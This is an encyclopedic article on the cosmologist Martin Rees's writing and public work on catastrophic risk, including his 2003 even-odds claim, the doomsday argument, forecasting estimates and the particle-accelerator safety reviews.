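# Martin Rees on catastrophic technological risk: his books, his Cambridge centre and his work in Parliament

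## Who Martin Rees is and what he means by catastrophic risk

Martin Rees, Lord Rees of Ludlow (born 1942), is a British cosmologist. Since the early 2000s he has argued in books, lectures and Parliament that technology could wreck civilisation this century. He made his name in astrophysics and later held several of the most senior posts in British science. In 2012 he and two others set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University to study such dangers. He has never been a specialist in biology, computing or risk analysis, as he acknowledges.

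### Career and offices

Rees grew up in Shropshire, the only child of two teachers who ran their own progressive boarding school, and studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge. In *Martin Rees* (2017), an interview about his life that the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane recorded in 2007, he recalled realising that he was no real mathematician, thinking about economics, and then being lucky enough to become a research student of the cosmologist Dennis Sciama. He started in 1964, two years behind Stephen Hawking in the same group, and within a few years astronomers had good evidence for the Big Bang and for black holes. Rees finished his doctorate in 1967, became a professor at Sussex in 1972, and soon returned to Cambridge to succeed the astronomer Fred Hoyle.

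He studies how the first stars and galaxies formed, as well as violent objects such as gamma-ray bursts, which release more energy in a fraction of a second than the sun does in its lifetime. He was early to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the very bright cores of some distant galaxies. In 1968 he published what he believes was the first paper on the polarisation of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, about 30 years before anyone observed it. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *On the Best Use of Science to Safeguard Humanity*, he described his thinking as "synoptic or synthetic". He likes to enter a subject early and work out the general ideas rather than the details. He also likes to pursue rival explanations at the same time, so that he has no great stake in any of them. His writing on catastrophe likewise covers a lot of ground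 early and leaves the detail to other people.

Newspapers usually call Rees the Astronomer Royal, a title he held from 1995 to 2025. The Crown created the post in 1675 to find a way of determining longitude at sea, and its holder worked at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. It is now an honour with almost no duties. The holder is supposed to advise the monarch on astronomy, and the pay is £100 a year, according to *Martin Rees interview* (2022), a New Scientist piece reposted by Science Spies. On 30 July 2025 the British government announced that the King had approved Michele Dougherty, a space physicist at Imperial College London, as the next holder (*First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, 2025). Rees was retiring after 30 years, according to the research funding body UKRI (*STFC's Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*).

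His other offices involved more work. He was Master of Trinity College from 2004 to 2012 and president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. The Royal Society job took so much time that, he told Macfarlane, he might have declined the Trinity post had he known the presidency was coming. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 as a crossbench peer. Crossbenchers ordinarily belong to no political party, but he told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that he had been a member of the Labour Party for more than 40 years. He added that he had introduced no important legislation and had mostly helped to produce reports.

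In the same conversation Rees described three ways scientists grow old. Some give up research, some carry on with what they are good at, and some get bored and overreach into fields where they lack the background. His examples of the last were Linus Pauling, William Shockley and Hoyle, his own predecessor. He put himself partly among those who turn to other things and partly among those who carry on. The best reply to a critic who might put him with Hoyle is probably the one he gave about his 2003 book in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he was writing as "a generally concerned scientist", not as an astronomer, and quoted specialists where he could.

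### From arms control to new technologies

Rees came to the subject through concern about nuclear weapons. He went on marches as a student. He told the Academy of Achievement that in the 1980s he belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and was quite involved in Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear war.

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and is named after the Nova Scotia village where it held its first conference in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met off the record, as individuals rather than delegates, and what they learned reached their governments. The movement shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat, which British Pugwash (2025) says was the first time the prize went jointly to an organisation and a person. Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist who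 had joined the wartime bomb project for fear that Hitler would get the weapon first, and left once that fear had gone. Rees, who knew him well, credited the Pugwash meetings in a memorial lecture, *Dark Material* (2006), with making it easier to reach the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and the later treaty limiting anti-missile defences. That is an admirer's judgement, and both governments had their own reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

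Rees took from Rotblat, and from other bomb physicists such as Hans Bethe, the idea that scientists have a duty to try to encourage good uses of their discoveries and prevent dangerous ones, even though they may have no control over how others use them. He told the Academy of Achievement that this duty, which once fell on nuclear physicists, now also falls on people working in microbiology, genetics, artificial intelligence and computer networks. He told Vision that he put together his 2003 book from the notes for talks he had been giving for years on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment.

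Rees's concern moved from bombs to laboratories for roughly these reasons. A nuclear weapon requires large, conspicuous facilities, so only states or big organisations can build one, and inspectors have some hope of monitoring them. Work on dangerous pathogens requires only small equipment that many universities and companies already own for legitimate purposes. More people become able to do great harm as the techniques spread, and a tiny fraction of any large population will want to, while others will do it by accident. Because travel, trade and communications now connect the world, a local disaster could spread. In the 2006 lecture, Rees called this danger one of "error or terror".

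The argument gets its force from the step from few actors to many, but the lesson of Pugwash does not apply to that step. Back-channel talks work between two governments, not with a lone fanatic. Rees more or less concedes this. In interviews published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he compared enforcing rules on biotechnology worldwide to enforcing drug and tax laws worldwide, and called it hopeless. Still, he said in the lecture that it was naive to want to put the brakes on the science itself, since the same discoveries bring the benefits. He described himself to the foundation as a technological optimist but a political pessimist.

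His work as an astronomer gives him a second reason for concern. In Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, he wrote that a cosmic perspective sharpens his concern. The sun is less than halfway through its life, so intelligent life could have billions of years ahead of it, and a mistake made now might forfeit all of that. But this argument applies only to a loss from which there is no recovery, which Rees thinks is unlikely.

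### Civilisational and existential risk

Civilisational risk is the chance of a setback that present-day civilisation does not survive, even if humans do. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A nuclear war between the superpowers in the 1980s would have been a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. Rees said in his 2006 lecture that such a war could have killed a billion people and devastated the fabric of civilisation. The world then held nearly five billion people, so most would have survived the attack, many of them far from any target. The northern countries would have largely lost their cities, governments, power stations and hospitals, and the rest of the world would have lost much of the trade it relied on. Survivors would still have farmed and raised children, and their descendants might eventually have built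 another civilisation. The war would have been an existential catastrophe only if the survivors had then died out, for example because smoke in the upper atmosphere ruined harvest after harvest, or if they had never managed to recover.

Rees does not always keep to the distinction. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviewer asked both him and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, "what is existential risk?" Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the strict definition. Rees said that he did not want to go into semantics and spoke of global risks involving a "catastrophic setback to civilization". In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he called it "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, but thought we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. The even odds for which his 2003 book became known also concern civilisation. This matters for judging him because the two claims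 need different evidence, since historians can study many civilisations that fell but no case of human extinction.

He also thinks that modern societies are more fragile than older ones. During the Black Death, he told the foundation, about a third of the people in some towns died and the rest fatalistically went on as before. People today expect a hospital bed, and he feared that order could break down once an epidemic had overwhelmed the hospitals. In a 2017 interview with the publisher David Hulme, *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, he suggested that a casualty rate of one in a thousand might be enough to cause this. Covid-19 later killed roughly three people in every thousand in both Britain and the United States. Hospitals ran out of room in places, but public order held, so the threshold Rees suggested looks too low. The deaths came in waves over several years, though, which must have helped,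 and a faster or deadlier disease could go differently.

### Bioterror, bioerror and low-probability risks

Bioterror is the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen. Bioerror is Rees's own word for an accidental biological disaster as bad as an attack. His usual example of bioterror is a fanatic who thinks there are too many people on the planet and does not care which of them die. An example of bioerror would be a modified influenza virus escaping from a laboratory. Rees worries that gain-of-function experiments, in which researchers make a virus more virulent or easier to transmit, could lead to either, since the virus could leak or somebody could copy the method. The distinction matters in practice because keeping malicious people out of laboratories does not prevent honest mistakes. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he ranked bioterror and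 bioerror highest among his concerns for the following 10 to 20 years.

Both are low-probability, high-impact risks, meaning events that are unlikely in any one year but would do enormous damage. A hypothetical example shows why they deserve attention. Suppose a disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening in a given year and would kill a billion people. Over a century, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The average toll is a million deaths a year, not far short of the number who die on the world's roads. Governments work on road safety all the time because road deaths come steadily, but it is easy to ignore a disaster that does not happen in almost any year and would cause all its deaths at once.

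Rees made the same point to Scientific American, saying that CSER would have justified its cost if it could reduce the probability of catastrophe by even one part in a million. On the figures above, reducing the chance of a billion deaths by one in a million saves a thousand lives on average, which is a good return for a small research centre. But the same arithmetic can justify work on any disaster if the assumed damage is high enough. Distinguishing serious dangers from fanciful ones also requires estimating their probability, and new technologies have hardly any record on which to base an estimate.

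### Who else was writing around 2000

The philosopher John Leslie wrote about human extinction before Rees did. His book *The End of the World* (1996) put the risk at about 30 per cent over the next five centuries. Leslie relied partly on the "doomsday argument", which goes back to Brandon Carter, another of Sciama's students. If humanity were going to last for millions of years and number in the trillions, people alive now would be among the very earliest humans. According to the argument, that would be surprising, so we should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will die out relatively soon. *Our final hour* (2003), the American edition of Rees's book, has a chapter called "The doomsday philosophers".

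Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closer to Rees's theme. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired magazine in April 2000, he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups with the right knowledge cause mass destruction without large facilities. Rees's central worry was therefore already in print, but the two men differed over the remedy. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work altogether.

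In 2002 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paper that gave "existential risk" its technical meaning, which is close to the one Ó hÉigeartaigh used. Bostrom was a transhumanist, someone who hopes that people will use technology to outgrow their biological limits. In a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the first of three waves of existential risk research to transhumanism. Rees shares some of the transhumanist interest in what might come after humans, but he came to the subject through the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and regretted it.

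### Timeline

- 1983: Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut publish a paper on whether particle accelerators could set off a cosmic disaster.
- 2002: Rees predicts publicly that bioterror or bioerror will kill a million people by 2020.
- 2003: He publishes *Our Final Century*, which appears in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.
- 2012: He founds CSER with the philosopher Huw Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn.
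- 2017: The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the other side of the 2002 prediction, and it becomes a bet.
- 2018: Rees publishes *On the Future*, and from then on speaks increasingly about AI.
- 2020–2021: A House of Lords committee holds the inquiry into extreme risks that he had proposed.
- 2022: He publishes *If Science Is to Save Us*.

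## The 2003 book and its claim of even odds

Basic Books published *Our Final Hour* in the United States in March 2003, and Heinemann published it in Britain on 1 May as *Our Final Century*. The book has fewer than 190 pages before the notes. Roughly the first two-thirds cover nuclear weapons, biological and computer attacks, asteroids, environmental damage, and physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the planet. Rees then turns to the future of science, life elsewhere in the universe and space travel. His stated theme is that humanity has never been in greater danger than it is now.

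### The argument

Rees did not set out his case formally, but it comes down to four claims:

1. New technology, above all in biology and computing, gives individuals and small groups the power to do mass harm.
2. Some of them will use that power, and others will make mistakes with it.
3. Nobody can enforce rules on the technology everywhere.
4. In an interconnected world, the damage spreads far beyond the place where it starts.

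Rees made the point about power most dramatically in the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces. In the twentieth century, only the few people in charge of nuclear states could cause destruction on the largest scale. Later in this century, he suggested, ordinary citizens might be able to, and if millions of people had that power, a single irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He doubted that the world would ever reach that point, because such a situation might be too unstable to come about, like a very tall house of cards. But he expected that, perhaps within a decade, some individuals would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks without an organisation like al-Qaeda behind them. In his Times Higher Education article of the same year, he gave this power to "millions of people". That is a big difference, because the risk grows with the number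 of people who could cause a disaster. No lone attacker killed thousands of people with a pathogen or a computer in the decade that followed, which counts a little against his timing, although he had predicted only that individuals would be able to do so.

It is hard to dispute that some people will misuse a dangerous technology or make mistakes with it. Rees thought that by mid-century people might live much longer and alter their minds with drugs or implants, but that there would still be embittered loners and accidents in well-run institutions. It is less certain how many people would both want to kill on a huge scale and be able to. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on such risks. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, summarised the participants' reasoning about biological weapons. Many could not see why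 anyone would choose a disease over bullets or poison, which are easier to aim at particular people. Some answered that a person who wants to kill everyone does not need to choose targets. Participants also disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough.

Rees made his bluntest comment on enforcement in 2018, when he told Undark that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." Even if that is literally true, regulation is still useful, because a safety rule followed by half the world's laboratories can prevent a good share of the accidents.

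Robert Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had a recent example of how damage spreads when he reviewed the book in *End of the world?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). On 14 August that year, a fairly small disruption in Ohio caused one part of the electricity network after another to fail, and most of the north-eastern United States lost power. The lights also went out in Park's office, although Maryland lay outside the affected grid, and no one seemed to understand why. Power came back within days, partly because most of the country still had electricity and engineers to spare and was connected closely enough to help.

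Even if all four claims are true, they show only that there will be more disasters, and worse ones. For civilisation to end, defences must also fail to keep up, and the damage must come faster than people can repair it. Rees answered this only briefly, picturing a series of attacks, each made worse by media coverage and by the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next, until society gradually broke down. That is possible, but it is the weakest step in the argument, since many countries have lived through years of bombing or terrorism without such a breakdown.

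### What has a 50 per cent chance

Rees wrote in the prologue that he gave "our present civilisation on Earth" at best an even chance of lasting out the century. When Vision's interviewer called 50-50 odds of survival "rather horrendous", Rees replied that he meant the survival of civilisation, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He had in mind a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war.

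Many accounts misstate Rees's claim, including the publishers' own. The American publisher's description of the book said the odds were for "our species" surviving the century, and so did a blurb for the British edition, subtitled *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* Another version of the British subtitle was "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in his Literary Review article *Apocalypse Now*, wrote that humankind had only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, then partly corrected himself by adding "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

 

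Julie Wakefield (2004) correctly reported in *Doom and Gloom by 2100*, a Scientific American profile, that Rees's odds were for the survival of civilisation. The line under the headline describes him as "calculating" the odds, but his own sentence begins with "I think", which presents them as a personal judgement.

Rees bears some of the blame for this confusion, because the text around the famous sentence makes it easy to read his odds as odds of extinction. Just before it, he suggests that here and now may be the most crucial place and time since the Big Bang, and just after it, he warns that technology could foreclose life's whole future. The title added to the confusion. Rees (2021) recalls in the paperback of *On the Future*, first published in 2018, that he had called the 2003 book *Our Final Century?* and that the British publisher deleted the question mark.

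### The arithmetic

A modest yearly risk can add up to a 50 per cent risk over a century. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of getting through the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is (1 − p)⁹⁷, which equals one half when p is about 0.71 per cent, or one in 140. Rees did not use this formula, but he wrote that a threat that seems modest year by year mounts up if it persists for decades.

A yearly risk of 0.71 per cent, the rate behind Rees's estimate, is hard to reconcile with his claim that humanity is more at risk than ever. He reported that some experts put the total risk of nuclear war during the Cold War as high as 50 per cent. Spread over 40 years, that is about 1.7 per cent a year, more than twice his rate. For his claim to hold, either those experts overestimated the risk or the yearly risk must rise well above 0.71 per cent later in the century. Rees's argument suggests such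 a rise, since he expected the technology to keep getting more powerful.

Tiny individual chances can add up to a large risk. Suppose a million people could each cause a disaster, each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year, and one disaster is enough to end civilisation. The risk is then about 1 per cent a year and about 62 per cent over 97 years. If each person's chance is ten times smaller, the 97-year risk falls to 9 per cent, and if it is ten times larger, disaster is all but certain. Nobody can measure these inputs to within a factor of ten. There is no count of the people who have the means, no record of how many would try to cause a disaster or cause one by accident, and no past case from which to judge whether the result would end civilisation or kill thousands.

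The calculation also treats the million people as independent, but their chances depend on shared facts, such as whether an amateur can make a contagious pathogen at all. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can, and an even chance that each person's chance of causing a disaster is twice that in the first example. The average chance per person stays the same, but the chance of at least one disaster by 2100 drops from 62 to 43 per cent. But if civilisation would collapse only after three disasters, which is closer to Rees's picture of repeated attacks, the correlation roughly doubles the risk of collapse, from 7.5 to 15 per cent.

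The risk may also change over time. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years as defences improve, the total risk by 2100 is about 25 per cent. If instead 10,000 people have the means at the start and their number doubles every decade, the total is only about 3 per cent by 2050 but nearly 70 per cent by 2100, so civilisation's survival until 2026 is weak evidence against Rees. Even at a constant risk of 0.71 per cent a year, civilisation had an 85 per cent chance of surviving that long.

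### The doomsday argument

Rees gave six pages to the doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, a case for pessimism that needs no facts about technology. A blogger quoted his account at length in *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004).

Two identical urns can illustrate the doomsday argument. One holds tickets numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random, draw a ticket and get number 6. The chance of that was one in 10 with the first urn and one in 1,000 with the second, so the odds are 100 to 1 that you chose the first. In the doomsday argument, your ticket is your place in the order of all human births. Rees put the number of people born before us at about 60 billion. He compared a future in which the total stops at 100 billion, because humanity dies out or shrinks drastically within a century or two, with one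 in which trillions more are born.

Take ten trillion as the total for the long future. A place near 60 billion is then 100 times as likely if the total is only 100 billion, and Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds accordingly:

odds of the short future afterwards = odds beforehand × (10 trillion ÷ 100 billion)

Someone who initially gave the short future a 1 per cent chance ends up giving it about 50 per cent, and an initial 50 per cent becomes 99 per cent.

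Rees called extinction unlikely, which is hard to do if one accepts this argument, so he can hardly have relied on it. He ended the chapter by recalling George Orwell's remark that only an intellectual could believe something so foolish, and then conceded that the flaw was not easy to find.

The blogger objected that all the tickets are in the urn before anybody draws, whereas nobody picked us at random from a completed list of humans, since the later ones do not exist yet. He also asked why we should count people and not years. Humans have been around for tens of thousands of years, so by the same reasoning they should expect tens of thousands more. Mark Greenberg warned in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, that quick objections tend to fail under scrutiny. The blogger's first objection does not settle the matter, because defenders say only that you should reason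 as if you were a random human. A deeper reply is that, even if you should reason this way, a future with 100 times as many people also gives you 100 times as many chances to exist, which exactly cancels the hundredfold shift. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply is legitimate.

Carter himself no longer draws an alarming conclusion about the near future. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls first presenting the argument some 40 years earlier, at a Cambridge meeting that Rees had organised. He had assumed that the population had always doubled at a steady pace, which would mean that the people now alive were a large share of everyone who has ever lived, and that the end was due within a few generations. He then looked at the population figures and found that growth had been very slow for most of history, so roughly 100 billion people had lived, about ten times as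 many as were alive now. On his principle we should expect a similar number still to come, which would take more than 700 years at today's birth rate. He calls this "relatively encouraging" for anyone worried about a catastrophe in our own lifetimes.

*Doomsday rings twice*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, presents a later variant that bears more directly on Rees. It assumes that you are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. If humanity has a vast future that depends on this century, people alive now are among the most important ever. Such a future therefore becomes less likely, and early extinction more likely. Anyone who agrees with Rees that this century is uniquely crucial has to answer this argument, although it depends on much the same disputed assumption about being a typical human.

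### Reviews and the charge of guesswork

Grayling praised the book as lucid, calm and free of scaremongering. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the odds correctly but doubted them. He had greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense, "at least once the problems are recognised", but that recognition may come too late if the first sign of a problem is the disaster itself. He also wanted more on new natural diseases such as SARS, a criticism that looks sound since the Covid-19 pandemic.

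Park disputed one of the specific dangers Rees had discussed, "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might escape and turn everything into copies of themselves. Rees accepted that this was remote but thought the stakes made it worth considering. Park put the risk at zero, because bacteria already are tiny self-copying machines and have not consumed the Earth, since they run out of food and cannot travel far on their own. This is a strong argument, but it does not quite justify zero, because an engineer might design a machine that could consume more kinds of material. Park also pointed out that too much caution can kill people. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, he wrote, scientists could not have identified the infection before patients had full-blown AIDS, and far more people would have died.

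In a review for the Independent, the science writer Jon Turney (2003) called Rees's even odds "pretty much guesswork", though he did not find that reassuring. He thought the book worth reading but complained that Rees offered few remedies beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting much more surveillance.

Turney was right about the number. Rees more or less admitted this when he told Vision that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether things would improve or end in catastrophe. The figure seems to mean only that he didn't know which would happen, and that is no reason to think the two equally likely. Someone who knew just as little but also allowed for a century with neither outcome might have said one in three.

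The best reply is that the case for action does not depend on the number being right. Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing such disasters, and a government that spends almost nothing is in effect guessing that the risk is close to zero, with no better evidence than Rees had. If the true figure were 5 per cent, his estimate would be ten times too high, but most of his recommendations would still make sense. This defends the book better than it defends the headline figure, because Rees had no means of knowing that the odds were fifty-fifty.

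### Later estimates

Others have since estimated similar risks, but for different events. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one chance in six of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were either experts on the various risks or "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

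| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | By 2100 | At least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Next 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 9% |
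| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | By 2100 | 1% |

Rees and Ord could both be right if about a third of collapses are permanent, because a collapse from which people recover after a few centuries counts towards Rees's figure but not Ord's. Rees's figure is harder to reconcile with the tournament's. The end of civilisation would almost certainly kill more than a tenth of humanity, and unless it happened slowly, it would count as one of the tournament's catastrophes. The superforecasters' median for those was 9 per cent, less than a fifth of Rees's figure.

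The tournament's estimates have their own weaknesses. Many of the experts came from groups already worried about extinction, and 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes such risks seriously. Participants who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that temperament played a part. Months of argument changed few minds. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made the estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower.

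Skill at short-range prediction does not guarantee skill at this either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

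This weakens the superforecasters' low figures mainly on AI, where they and the experts also disagreed most. It gives little support to Rees's estimate. Todd scored predictions of what AI can do rather than the harm it causes, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Rees also based his 2003 odds mostly on biology and treated superintelligent computers as one of several more speculative dangers.

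### How Rees restated the risk

Rees later gave the odds less prominence. In *On the Future* he summed up the 2003 book by saying that he had not thought we would wipe ourselves out, but had thought we would be "lucky to avoid devastating breakdowns". He told the Sunday Times much the same in 2018, predicting a "bumpy ride" through the century, according to CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*. These predictions are easier to defend than the original claim, partly because they are weaker. A devastating breakdown need not end civilisation, and "bumpy ride" could describe almost any bad decade.

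In the preface to the 2021 paperback, Rees went further in one respect, writing that a collapse might be temporary but might also do so much environmental or genetic damage that the survivors could never rebuild a civilisation like the present one. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. He also relied more on the case for insurance. Estimates put the cost of Covid-19 at more than $20 trillion over five years, and he asked whether it would not have been prudent to spend several hundred billion on preparing for such events. Spending $300 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such pandemic by 1.5 percentage points, and this calculation doesn't require an estimate of civilisation's odds of survival.

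Rees (2022) returned to the theme at the age of 80 in *If Science is to Save Us*. Publishers Weekly's review, *If Science Is to Save Us*, lists the three linked challenges he opens with: feeding and powering a growing population without further damaging the climate, handling the ethics of biotechnology, and letting AI transform the economy although it can malfunction. The reviewer in The Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022) understood him to argue that the existential stakes were higher than ever. Rees wrote that "the whole future of our species" depends on using science for social benefit, which invites the same misreading as in 2003.

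## Particle accelerators and very small chances of total loss

Particle accelerators, unlike most of the dangers in the 2003 book, fell within Rees's field, and there was much more data on how likely they were to cause a disaster. In 1983 Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut published a two-page paper in Nature, "How stable is our vacuum?", on whether a physics experiment could destroy the Earth and everything beyond it. They used observations of cosmic rays to show that the chance was negligible. Twenty years later Rees took up the harder question of how small such a risk must be before anyone may take it.

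### Hut and Rees on the vacuum

Physicists use the word "vacuum" for space without any particles in it. That space still contains fields, which may have settled into a stable state that is not the lowest in energy, as a ball can come to rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If so, a small bubble of space could drop to the lower state. A tiny bubble would collapse, because forming its wall would take more energy than the drop released inside it. But volume grows faster than surface area, so a bubble above a certain size would keep growing at close to the speed of light, too fast for anyone to see it coming. It would change the properties of the particles that make up all known matter.

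Space has lasted for over ten billion years, so such bubbles must form very rarely on their own, if they form at all. Hut and Rees asked whether an accelerator could trigger one by concentrating enough energy in one spot. To find out, they looked at cosmic rays, fast particles that cross space and sometimes hit the Earth. As Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability*, cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere with collision energies of up to 1,000 TeV (TeV is a unit of particle energy). That is far higher than in any laboratory, but physicists might build machines later this century that exceed it. He and Rees therefore needed more violent collisions, which occur when two cosmic rays meet head-on. When a particle hits a stationary target, most of the energy goes into pushing the debris forwards, whereas in a head-on collision all of it is available to trigger a bubble.

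They calculated that about 100,000 collisions at 100 million TeV or more had taken place within our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. That energy is about seven million times that of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. A bubble that started anywhere in that region would already have arrived. Lower-energy collisions, closer to those in accelerators, have been far more common.

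This is a good argument because it hardly depends on theory. Nobody has to know what the lower state would be like, as long as the same collisions have happened in nature far more often than they will in any laboratory. The argument also still holds up. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of experts, explains that our vacuum could be impermanent, but that this conclusion extrapolates from known physics to energies far beyond any experiment.

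### The scare of 1999

The subject reached the newspapers in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to Scientific American to ask whether it might create a black hole. The magazine printed a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who did not think this was credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the affair, Wilczek added, apparently as an afterthought, that it was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine would make strangelets. But he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth", as Steve Mirsky of Scientific American later recalled.

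A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Some theorists think this matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, since it would collect electrons and sit in the nearest solid like any other nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them, grow, and attract more. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might then convert the planet into a ball with a radius of roughly 100 metres.

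### Two safety reviews

Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* dismissed black holes because gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form one by a factor of about 10²². For vacuum decay, it updated the work of Hut and Rees. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. RHIC would collide gold nuclei, which are rarer than iron in cosmic rays. This weakens the bound on the risk by a factor of ten billion, but the bound is still far below any figure that could cause concern.

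The danger from strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, was harder to dismiss. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster: strange matter has to be stable in bulk, strangelets have to last long enough, they have to be negatively charged, and the collider has to be able to make them. They thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface over five billion years without turning it into strange matter.

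Dar and colleagues found a weakness in this argument. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its debris forwards at almost the speed of light, so any strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. In RHIC, two beams meet with equal and opposite momentum and could leave a strangelet nearly at rest. The natural equivalent is a collision in space between two cosmic rays of similar energy. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the slow ones would drift into the gas from which stars form, and the stars would later blow up. Since a galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years, the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the annual chance of disaster is at most one in 500 million.

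Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted more than about a ten-millionth of a second before decaying might do harm on Earth, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. They did not think this made RHIC dangerous, because a gap in the astronomical evidence does not make strangelets more likely, and they based their case for safety on the theory.

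The table gives the main bounds for a ten-year run, multiplied in the last column by the six billion people then alive.

| Danger and evidence | Chance of disaster at most | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay, from cosmic rays in our past light cone | 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ | About 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Strangelets, from the Moon, on the most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
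| Strangelets, from the Moon, on the least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Strangelets, from supernovae, if they destroy the Earth quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Strangelets, from supernovae, if they destroy it over up to a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

### How small is small enough

Rees called one chapter of the 2003 book "Extreme risks: a Pascalian wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite gain or loss should outweigh any finite stake. He asks how small a risk to everyone must be before an experiment goes ahead, and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, tried to quantify the acceptable risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he complained that nobody seemed to have examined the question seriously before.

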